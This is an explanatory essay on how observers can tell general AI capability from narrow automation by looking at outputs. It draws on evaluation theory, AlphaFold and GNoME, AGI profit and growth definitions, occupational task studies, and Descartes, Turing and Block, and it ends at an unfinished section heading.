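# Telling general AI capability from narrow automation by a system's outputs

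## Inferring what a system can do from what it produces

Some automated systems do one job, or a few closely related jobs, and are no help when the work changes. Others do many kinds of work, including work nobody prepared them for. Anyone trying to judge where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading needs to know which kind of system they are looking at. Customers, regulators and forecasters rarely get to examine a system's design, so they have to judge what else it could do from what it produces. The builders often have much the same problem. Hernández-Orallo noted in *AI Evaluation* (2014) that as AI systems grow too complicated to analyse on paper, researchers fall back on studying their behaviour.

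The contrast between narrow and general systems predates today's chatbots. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that around the turn of the century some computer scientists felt their field had shrunk to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They adopted the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to recall an older and wider aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, recalls in the same article that the phrase was a pejorative for colleagues with more limited goals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "narrow AI" for a system that does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess, and "general-purpose AI" for one that can do a variety of tasks.

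### Three examples and the terms for describing them

A factory line might run all night with nobody in the building. Robot arms load metal blanks, machine tools cut them, a camera picks out defective parts, and by morning several thousand identical valve bodies sit on pallets.

Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Version 6 of the public database of its predictions holds 241,070,489 structures, according to the *AlphaFold Database release notes* from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), Google DeepMind's partner in the database. EMBL counts more than three million people who have used the database.

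A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, and with the right software it can also open files and send messages. An office manager might have one check a supplier's invoices against the orders on Monday. On Tuesday it might draft a reply to a complaint, then work out why two copies of a spreadsheet give different totals. By Friday it might have finished forty tasks, almost no two of them alike.

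A *task* is a kind of work together with a standard of success, and an *instance* is one case of it. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses the example of mazes: finding a path through a maze is a task, and each particular maze is an instance. In the same way, cutting valve bodies is one task with thousands of instances a night. (Software engineers often use "task" for a single test item, which can make a system's range look wider than it is.)

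*Output* is whatever the system delivers, such as a part, a prediction or a corrected file. With software, it is better to check the output itself than the system's report of it. A booking program may finish with a message that it has reserved a flight, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. *Output volume* is the number of units of work a system produces in a given time, regardless of their variety. *Breadth* is the number of different kinds of task it does acceptably. *Skill* is performance on a particular task, whether it comes from programming, training or memorised answers. The factory line has high volume, high skill at cutting valve bodies and almost no breadth, while the office agent has a far lower volume.

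The line and AlphaFold are examples of *narrow automation*, which is machinery or software that does a fixed set of tasks its makers built, programmed or trained it to do. *General capability* is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for, without anyone re-engineering it for each. The office agent may have general capability, since it did forty varied jobs in a week, but an observer who knows nothing else about it cannot rule out that somebody prepared it for each one.

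No sharp line separates general systems from narrow ones, and AlphaFold is a borderline case. Bengio and colleagues classify a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to related problems, like predicting where a small molecule will bind or designing certain peptides. That classification is reasonable for a report on risk, but for judging general capability, it also matters who does the adapting. To the extent that a specialist has to rework the model for each new use, part of the model's range of uses comes from the specialist.

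An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. The office system is an agent because what it does after opening the spreadsheet depends on what it finds there. The *harness* is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Testing an agent means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic points out, so some of what looks like the model's ability may come from the harness.

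### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's *performance*, what it does on a given occasion, from its *competence*, the underlying capacity that may or may not show in what it does. For example, a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for speakers of a language in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued for applying it to machines.

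Performance can also overstate what a system can do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe one student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails from nerves. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, turn the idea into something closer to a test, on which a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to stay neutral on whether a model is an agent. "Reliably" excludes lucky successes, and the "if" allows for a system that could do the task but did not on this occasion.

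Knowing a system's competence is useful to an outside observer because it helps predict what the system would do on tasks that nobody has yet given it. Burden argues that all evaluation is for prediction in this sense, since anyone who declares a system fit for its purpose is forecasting how it will behave in use.

The prediction contains two inferences that are easy to confuse. The first is from past instances of a task to future instances of the same task. If the line cut good valve bodies last night, it will probably cut good ones tonight. The second is from one task to different tasks. Even a long record of cutting valve bodies gives little reason to think the line could make a door hinge tomorrow.

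AlphaFold shows why generalising to new instances of a task should be distinguished from generalising to new tasks. Its database covers far more proteins than those whose structures laboratories have determined, so AlphaFold must be doing more than repeating known answers. It generalises impressively from protein to protein, but that gives no reason to think it could do an unrelated task, such as checking an invoice. A *held-out test*, whose items the system and its developers have not seen, has a similar limit. It guards against memorised answers, but if every item is a new instance of a familiar task, it supports a conclusion about that task only. Hernández-Orallo was concerned with generalising to new tasks when he proposed defining AI as the engineering of machines that do "tasks they have never seen" and for which nobody has prepared them.

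Outputs can fail to settle even the shorter inference. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls this problem underdetermination, meaning that systems with very different internal workings can give the same answers to the same inputs. In an example from Millière and Rathkopf, one program holds a giant table of memorised sums, and another has learned a general method of addition. Their answers agree on every sum in the table, so an observer can tell them apart only by setting a sum outside it.

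Millière and Rathkopf think it doesn't matter whether the second program adds the way people do, and they criticise the habit of treating an unfamiliar method as a sign of missing competence. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* addresses a stronger claim, that a system has a competence in the human sense, and internal workings matter much more for that claim. A forecaster can mostly ignore this dispute, because a forecast depends on whether the method, human or not, keeps working when the questions change.

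People constantly infer what else someone can do from how they perform one task, and they are usually right. Someone who can draft a sound contract can probably also summarise a meeting and notice a wrong date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long warned that this habit misleads when the performer is a machine, a point that the blog post *Performance and Competence*, on Inframethodology, discusses. Mitchell similarly remarks that a machine may achieve an exam score without being able to do the other things that a person with that score could do. The inference works for people because of background facts about them, and an observer has to establish separately whether similar facts hold for a given machine.

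Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. If the office agent fails to produce a chart, it may be unable to plan one, but it's also possible that the harness lacks permission to open the data file or that the request was ambiguous. Millière and Rathkopf call obstacles like the last two auxiliary factors. They complain that researchers who study language models almost always use the gap between performance and competence to discount successes, and rarely to excuse failures.

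If every failure can be blamed on something other than a lack of competence, no evidence can count against a claim of competence. Firestone's examples suggest removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but their hands are clumsy, so psychologists measured where babies look instead. They found that babies stare longer at objects that float without support. Chimpanzees do not speak, possibly because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which was much stronger evidence of missing competence than the failure to speak.

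### Evaluating tasks and evaluating abilities

Most testing of AI goes task by task. The evaluator chooses a set of exercises, runs the system on them and averages the results. Hernández-Orallo writes the average as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every exercise μ in M.

Here π is the system, M is the set of exercises, R(π, μ) is the system's result on exercise μ, E[R] is the expected result over repeated tries, and p(μ) is the weight given to the exercise. The evaluator chooses both M and p, and the score depends heavily on that choice. Suppose a maze solver always gets through small mazes but gets through only one large maze in five. If nine-tenths of the test mazes are small, it scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If half are small, the same solver scores 0.60. A kind of exercise outside M has no term in the sum, so the score gives no information about it unless the observer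 has some further reason to connect it with the exercises in M.

Ability-oriented evaluation is meant to provide that reason. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets its owner perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task but not sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. In Burden's version, the maze solver's result would be something like the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. This figure doesn't depend on the mix of mazes in the test, and an observer can use it to predict how the solver will do on a maze of an untested size.

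Nobody can observe an ability directly, so the evaluator has to infer it from many performances, using a theory of what makes each instance difficult. That theory may be wrong. Burden warns in particular against tests that are valid for one kind of subject and useless for another. A dog, for example, would score zero on a written intelligence test mainly because it cannot read. An evaluator may also credit the system with an ability that belongs to its designers. Hernández-Orallo notes that programs entered in planning competitions do plan, but they cannot determine when a new problem calls for planning. Researchers decide that and build in the planner where it is needed.

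Hernández-Orallo advises using task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, object that this division fits real machines badly. Many specialised systems work among people and other machines in changing surroundings, and they could not do even their one job without somewhat general abilities to cope with surprises. The advice also fails an outside observer who does not yet know whether the office agent is a specialist or a generalist, and so cannot choose the test by its type. It is safer to test for abilities in either case and to identify a narrow system by its failure to carry its success across tasks. Later proposals quantify this, some by how evenly a system succeeds and others by how little preparation it needs for something new.

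### Two errors and their effect on forecasts

An observer can take a specialised system for a general one, or a general system for a specialised one.

People easily make the mistake of inferring broad ability from success at one task. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an experimental study, found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses a thought experiment to show how this expectation can make a more capable model do worse in use. Two models are equally good, except that one can also answer questions on multivariable calculus, though not on single-variable calculus. That model does at least as well as the other on every question, but it does worse in use because people who have seen it handle the advanced material also trust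 it with the easier material.

Observers can also underestimate a system when an odd mistake, or a method no person would use, persuades them that it can do only a few things, though the fault affects a small part of a wide range of abilities. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people turned away from an algorithmic forecaster after watching it work, even when they had seen it outperform a human. It also argues that experience does not fully correct either overestimates or underestimates.

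The two errors distort different parts of a forecast. Suppose an office's work consists of a hundred tasks, and a new system handles invoices well. If the system is a specialist but the forecaster takes it for a generalist, they will predict that machines will soon do the other ninety-nine tasks, even though automating each one still requires its own engineering project. They will also misread growth, because a tenfold rise in invoices processed will look like a tenfold advance in AI even if the firm only bought more copies of the system.

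A forecaster who mistakes a general system for one that only processes invoices will assume that each remaining task needs its own automation project, and will predict dates that are years too late. The forecaster will also expect automation to spread gradually, because separate projects finish one at a time, whereas upgrading the model behind a general agent can improve its performance on dozens of tasks in the same month.

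Mistakes in such forecasts carry over into the policies governments base on them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Mistaking a narrow system for a general one makes a government more likely to act too early, and the opposite mistake makes it more likely to wait too long. Requiring more proof before calling any system general makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common. Meertens and colleagues instead recommend varying the tasks and conditions, so that tests can expose a narrow success and give a real ability more than one chance to appear.

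## How much a large volume of output shows

Output volume is often the first fact an outsider learns about a system. Companies publish it, newspapers repeat it, and a figure in the millions impresses even readers who know little about the work. People rarely spell out the argument they build on such a figure, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The system has produced a very large number of good outputs.
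2. A person would need great ability to produce so much, so the system has great ability.
3. Anything with great ability in one kind of work can do many other kinds.
4. Therefore the system is generally capable.

The number of outputs depends on how fast one machine works, how many machines are running, and for how long. A machine tool that cuts a hundred valve bodies an hour reaches a million after 10,000 hours. A hundred such tools reach a million in 100 hours, but none of them can do anything the single tool couldn't. A claim that the outputs are good also needs checking, since software can produce a million files faster than anyone can read a hundred.

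Judging a machine's output by the effort a person would need to produce it is misleading, because different tasks are hard for people and machines. A person would need unusual concentration and stamina to multiply ten thousand pairs of eight-digit numbers without a mistake, but a pocket calculator can do it without either. The hours a person would have spent are a fair measure of the time the machine saves, but a poor measure of what else it could do.

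The weakest step in the argument is the one from one kind of work to many others, because it assumes that abilities found together in people are also found together in machines. One could repair the argument by adding that the outputs are too varied for anyone to have prepared the system for all of them. The conclusion would then be far better supported, but the added support would come from the variety of the outputs, so a few varied jobs would be better evidence than millions of similar ones.

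A large volume of output is good evidence of reliability at the task that produced it, but not of ability at other tasks. Suppose a production line has made n valve bodies under steady conditions and inspectors have found no defects. By the statistical rule of three, the defect rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% after a hundred flawless parts and about three in a million after a million.

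### AlphaFold and GNoME

AlphaFold's database of 241 million predicted structures is about as large an output as any scientific AI system has. For version 6, EMBL-EBI added about 66 million predictions, removed 39 million and carried over 175 million with the same coordinates as in version 4, so nearly three-quarters of the structures had already been predicted by 2022. The additions and removals followed UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences, so the size of the database depends heavily on how many sequences biologists have catalogued.

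The best early evidence of AlphaFold's skill came from CASP14, a 2020 competition in which entrants predicted the structures of roughly a hundred proteins. Laboratories had worked out these structures but not yet published them. AlphaFold came first by a large margin. Because its predictions were checked against the laboratory results, they showed more about its accuracy than 200 million unchecked predictions could have.

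The database has also become more varied. In March 2026, EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* announced predictions for homodimers, which are pairs of identical proteins bound together. Predicting these is closely related to the original task. In October 2026, the database began to display what published papers report about individual residues, the amino acid units in a protein. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI explain that a separate language-processing model finds the residues in the papers. The new kind of output came from adding a second specialized system, though an outsider might suppose that AlphaFold had learned to read.

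Google DeepMind's GNoME, which predicts new crystals, prompted a public dispute about the volume of its output. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes the method. GNoME generates candidates, partly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimates each candidate's energy. A slower physics calculation then checks the promising ones, and the results are used to train the network further. A crystal counts as stable if it doesn't tend to break down into a lower-energy mixture of competing compounds. The process yielded 2.2 million structures, of which about 381,000 were stable even when compared with the other new ones. In its announcement, the company equated the 2.2 million with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

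The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri replied in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They looked for compounds that were novel, credible and useful, and found scant evidence of any. Many entries were trivial variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that make practical use unlikely. They also objected to calling the entries "materials" before anyone had shown a use for them. Still, they thought the method was sound and expected the list to contain some real novelties. Merchant and colleagues could also cite 736 of the structures that laboratories had made independently.

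The critique lowers the number of discoveries one should credit to GNoME, perhaps by a lot, but it makes little difference to whether GNoME is general. Even if all 381,000 crystals had been novel and useful, they would still have been answers to the single question of which arrangements of atoms are stable.

### Updating on what a system produces

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make to an observer's opinion. In its odds form, with G for "general", N for "narrow" and E for the evidence, it is

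P(G | E) / P(N | E) = [P(G) / P(N)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | N)].

The first factor on the right is the odds before the evidence. The second, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the system is general than if it is narrow.

Suppose an observer thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that a system is narrow, which gives a 10% probability that it is general. The system then produces a million identical parts. A narrow machine built to make that part would certainly do this, and suppose that a general system assigned to the job would too. The likelihood ratio of general to narrow is then 1, so the probability that the system is general stays at 10%. If anything, the ratio should be a little below 1, because few owners would use a general system for a job that a cheap narrow machine can do.

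A million parts of a system's output can add up to little evidence that the system is general, because the parts are not independent. Once the observer has seen the first thousand, the next one is nearly certain under both hypotheses, so it adds almost nothing. If the parts were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.00001, the ratios for a million of them would multiply to about 22,000, and the observer would be almost certain that the system was general.

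Now suppose the observer sets 20 unrelated tasks without warning and the system does all of them. Assume a general system would manage this 60% of the time and a narrow one 1% of the time, through luck or because the tasks happened to suit it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.60/0.01 = 60. Odds of 9 to 1 against the system being general become 60 to 9 in favour, a probability of 60/69, or about 87%. An observer who began at 99 to 1 against would reach only about 38%. These figures are illustrative, and the ratio of 60 in particular depends on a judgement about how often a narrow system would do all 20 tasks.

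That judgement depends on the tasks being unannounced. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the supplier got the list in advance and prepared a narrow system for every item, so that it passes as often as a general one would. The chance that a narrow system passes is then 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.069. The likelihood ratio drops from 60 to 8.7, and the probability that the system is general drops from 87% to 49%. Adding more tasks from the same list would hardly help, because a supplier who had the list could prepare for those too, so the observer would do better to work on keeping the tasks secret.

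### Variety, and why it is not enough

An observer who has only a log of outputs can at least measure how varied they are. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of outputs that belong to type i. The result is in bits. A million outputs of one type have p = 1 and an entropy of 0, however long the line keeps running. A thousand outputs spread evenly over 50 types have an entropy of log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. On this measure the smaller log is the more interesting one.

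Entropy also depends on the mix of work that customers order. Suppose the office agent handles 951 invoices and one job of each of 49 other types. It has done 50 types of work, but the entropy of its log is only about 0.56 bits because nearly all the jobs are invoices. Low entropy may mean that the system can do little other work, or that customers rarely asked for any.

A high score doesn't guarantee competence, because the formula doesn't measure the quality of the outputs. A program that filled in 50 kinds of form with random words would score 5.6 bits, and so would a collection of 50 separately written programs that each handled one kind of form. The observer also chooses the types, and can raise the score by counting invoices in euros and invoices in dollars as separate types.

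One remedy is to count only the work that a system does well. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) defines an agent's "intellectual breadth" as the entropy of its success across contexts, where a context combines an environment, a goal and a period of time. Each context has a weight for its importance and a score for how well the agent achieves the goal per unit of computing. The weighted scores, rescaled to add up to 1, replace the pᵢ. Random form-filling now scores zero because it achieves no goals.

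Because of the rescaling, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time in each of 50 equally weighted contexts has the same breadth, 5.6 bits, as one that succeeds 99% of the time in each, provided that each agent uses the same amount of computing in every context. Goertzel accepts this and describes breadth as largely independent of how capable the agent is. Anyone who reports a breadth figure should therefore include the success rate.

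### What production records can reveal

Some businesses keep records of how a system came to do each kind of work, which the volume and variety of its output don't reveal. Suppose two suppliers each add ten new kinds of task to an office system over a year. One spends 300 engineering hours on each addition and delivers it after six weeks, while the other spends three hours writing instructions and gets acceptable work the same afternoon. By the end of the year the two systems might produce identical logs, with the same volume and entropy, but the records of engineering hours and delays would distinguish them.

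Engineering hours per new task are the measure that best matches the definition of general capability, which requires that nobody re-engineer the system for each task. The figure has to include everyone's hours, because a supplier can cut its own to zero by leaving customers to write templates and correct mistakes. A gradual fall in hours could mean that the system is general, or that the team is reusing its tools to build narrow systems faster. Hours spent on a task unlike any earlier one are more informative, since the old tools won't fit it.

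The delay between the first request for a task and the first acceptable result is easier for an outsider to see. It is also noisier, because contracts, permissions and access to data take up some of the time. Long delays are weak evidence that a system is narrow. Consistently short delays on unfamiliar requests are stronger evidence that it is general, unless the supplier knew the requests in advance.

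Errors that appear when demand changes are useful because nobody has to stage a test. If a supplier of the office's paper starts sending invoices in Polish, or with two orders on one page, comparing the error rate before and after gives some idea of how much the system relied on the old format. But the observer has to check which part of the operation failed. In *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (2025), Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues compared the database's 20,504 full-length human structures with UniProt's sequences as of June 2025 and found 631 conflicts, about 3%. These arose because biologists had revised the sequences since 2021 and the stored structures had not been updated, not because AlphaFold had mispredicted the proteins. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, who maintain the database, acknowledge in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (2025) that it fell several years behind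 UniProt before version 6 caught up. AlphaFold could have processed the revised sequences without any redesign, so the lag is evidence of how often people ran it and has little bearing on its range.

### Profit as a test of general intelligence

Some definitions of advanced AI rely on much larger totals, such as a company's profits or a country's output. The best-known example comes from the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the partnership's terms, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what became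 of the definition.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, that the agreement recognised AGI only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most valuable work. If so, a highly profitable narrow system would not have qualified, nor would a general system that could not yet generate that much profit.

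A profit threshold has some merit as a contract term, because accountants can check it and the choice of test questions can't inflate it. But it is a poor measure of generality, since narrow AI could meet it and a general system could miss it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly by selling advertising, and Bengio and colleagues give ranking search results as an example of narrow AI. A general system could earn very little if competition from similar systems drove down the price. At the time of the report, OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029.

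The companies changed the procedure before anyone had to use it. In October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft had traded exclusivity for certainty and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

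### Growth as a test, and the bottleneck problem

In a 2025 podcast quoted by The Decoder, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He proposed a different benchmark, a world economy growing at 10% a year. AI forecasters had been using growth in a similar way for some time. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, counted software as transformative if its widespread use would raise the growth of the world economy to 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

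Growth is a better filter than profit because of bottlenecks. Suppose that each unit of a country's output requires the same fixed mix of tasks and takes one hour of labour in all. Machines then take over tasks that used a share s of that hour, and do them instantly and for nothing. Each unit still needs 1 − s hours of human work on the remaining tasks. If everyone whose job has gone moves to those tasks, the same workforce can produce

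1 / (1 − s)

times as much as before. Automating 10% of the labour multiplies output by 1/0.9, a gain of 11%. Automating half doubles it, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. These are upper limits, since real machines cost money and people take time to change jobs.

The formula doesn't include the speed of the machines. If a system did its 10% of the work a million times over, the country would have many half-finished products, but the gain would still be 11%. Spread over ten years, that gain adds about 1% a year, which would be easy to miss among an economy's ordinary ups and downs. A tenfold rise over the same ten years is growth of about 26% a year, which is within Cotra's range. Under these assumptions, no narrow system could make an economy meet the definition by itself.

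Fixed proportions is a strong assumption. If buyers can switch to whatever the machines make cheaply, automating a small share of tasks can raise the value of output by more than the formula allows. The test also measures the breadth of automation across the whole economy, not the breadth of any one system. A hundred specialist systems that each took over 0.9% of the labour would together automate 90% and produce the same tenfold rise. Slow growth does not prove that a system is narrow, either. A system able to do 90% of the work adds at most 11% to output if employers give it only a tenth of the work.

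Growth figures can also rise before AI has done any useful work, because building data centres counts as investment. According to Fortune (2025), the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. Furman added that without the investment boom, growth would probably not have been near zero, since interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other sectors would have grown more.

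Imports further reduce AI investment's contribution to US growth, because GDP counts only what a country produces at home. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* gives the example of a sofa that a US shop buys from China for $500 and sells for $1,000, which adds only about $500 to US GDP. The chips in American data centres come largely from Asia. After accounting for this, economists at Goldman Sachs put the contribution of AI investment to US growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

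Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the boom's effect on US GDP with the large economic model that the US Federal Reserve uses for its forecasts. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP in domestic production. The full simulation also gave a gain of 0.3%, which rose to 0.6% when Furman included the boom's rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, the signs of which Furman calls "debatable and not large".

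The data centres would have added the same 0.3% if they had all stood idle or all run AlphaFold. An observer using economic statistics to judge AI's abilities should therefore look at productivity rather than this spending. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects on productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in US productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the small effect is weak evidence about what the systems could do.

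### Whether automation arrives task by task or broadly

If AI systems were a collection of specialists, progress would likely be patchy, with a jump in one kind of work while the others stood still. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such jumps. It calls abrupt gains on narrow sets of tasks "crashing waves" and gradual gains across most tasks "rising tides".

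One study collected answers from 41 language models to realistic examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use it without edits. Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers scored 7 or more.

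The researchers then measured how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and found a gentle decline. When tasks took a person ten times as long, the success rate fell from 60% to about 53%. If the decline were steep, a model would do almost everything below some length and almost nothing above it, and each improvement would bring a new band of tasks within reach all at once. The decline was four times as steep in earlier results from METR, an organisation that times AI agents mainly on software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of task explains most of the difference, since software problems more often have a single right answer.

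A gentle slope shows that models do nearly as well on long tasks as on short ones, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of task they can do. The results by type of work are more direct evidence of breadth. Success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, and none of the 22 job families had a rate close to zero. Newer models also improved by broadly similar amounts in most families. Separate specialist systems would be unlikely to improve this evenly, but one would expect it if upgrading a single model improves its performance on many kinds of work.

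The study's design makes progress look somewhat broader than it is. The researchers kept only tasks on which another language model, GPT-4, predicted that AI would save at least 10% of the time, which removed much of the least suitable work. Every prompt contained all the necessary information, so the models never had to open a file or ask a colleague. The 69% for repair work covers only the written part of the job, not the physical repairs. The ratings also cover only models released up to the third quarter of 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. The study is still strong evidence of broad progress within text-based work, and far better evidence than a count of words generated would be.

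Other researchers measure breadth by counting the occupations in which people already use AI. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), matched millions of conversations with the company's Claude models to O*NET tasks. They found that Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three-quarters of the tasks in about 4%. This spread is more informative than the number of conversations because Anthropic had not built a separate product for each occupation.

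But people in almost every office occupation also use spreadsheets, and a spreadsheet program can't do accountancy, logistics or payroll by itself. The users bring the knowledge of each job and set the program up for it. Economists call inventions that spread this widely "general purpose technologies", and Carollo and colleagues list the signs as wide diffusion, related innovations and continued improvement in the core technology. Electricity has all three, yet it can't do any job unaided. A figure on AI use is therefore evidence about general capability only if it comes with an estimate of how much of the work the user did. Handa and colleagues roughly estimated that people handed a task over with little further involvement in 43% of the conversations and worked through it with the model in the other 57%.

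## Watching a system compared with questioning it

Someone who only watches a system sees the work that its owner and customers happen to give it, while someone who can question it can choose tasks its makers did not expect. The idea of using unexpected questions to expose a machine is much older than computers.

### Descartes' two tests

In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a real person from a machine that looked and moved like one. One was conversation. Descartes thought a machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in a certain place, but that it could not arrange words in different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

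Descartes's other test was the range of things a machine could do. He wrote that a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act from understanding. He argued that reason works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine's parts need a special arrangement for each action. He concluded that no machine could, in practice, contain enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life.

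High skill at one task would not have changed Descartes's mind. In the same part of the *Discourse*, he notes that a clock measures time more accurately than people can, despite their intelligence.

Computers have weakened one of Descartes's premises, that a machine needs a separate arrangement for every case. The same circuits can run any program, and a program for addition works on pairs of numbers that nobody anticipated. But his argument still applies to any machine that does need one. There are far more situations than its makers can prepare for, so an examiner can reveal its limits by finding one they left out.

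### Turing's game and Block's table

Alan Turing turned the conversation test into a procedure in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The questions can be about anything, and Turing's examples included a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

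Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question of whether machines can think. He treated success as enough to show thinking but did not require it, since a machine might think and still fail to pass for a person. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 BBC broadcast in which Turing added that a jury should judge many times and sometimes face a real man. Otherwise its members could answer "machine" every time without thinking about it.

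In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block pointed out how unreliable human judges are. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words and returning stock phrases. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

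To keep a judge's gullibility from affecting the result, Block considered defining intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that would meet this definition without being intelligent.

In Block's thought experiment, a team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. For consistency, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the examiner's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

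Block's argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a complete list of the sensible ones could in principle exist.
3. A machine that looks up its replies in this list has the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks for an hour.
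4. That machine is not intelligent, because its programmers thought of every reply.
5. Therefore intelligence is more than the capacity to reply sensibly, and depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Block supports the fourth step with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that Jones can play chess.

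Block argues that, by this reasoning, a computer program can still be intelligent even though people wrote it. If programmers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, they need not have thought of its answers themselves, and the intelligence it shows is its own.

### Whether the table machine is really unintelligent

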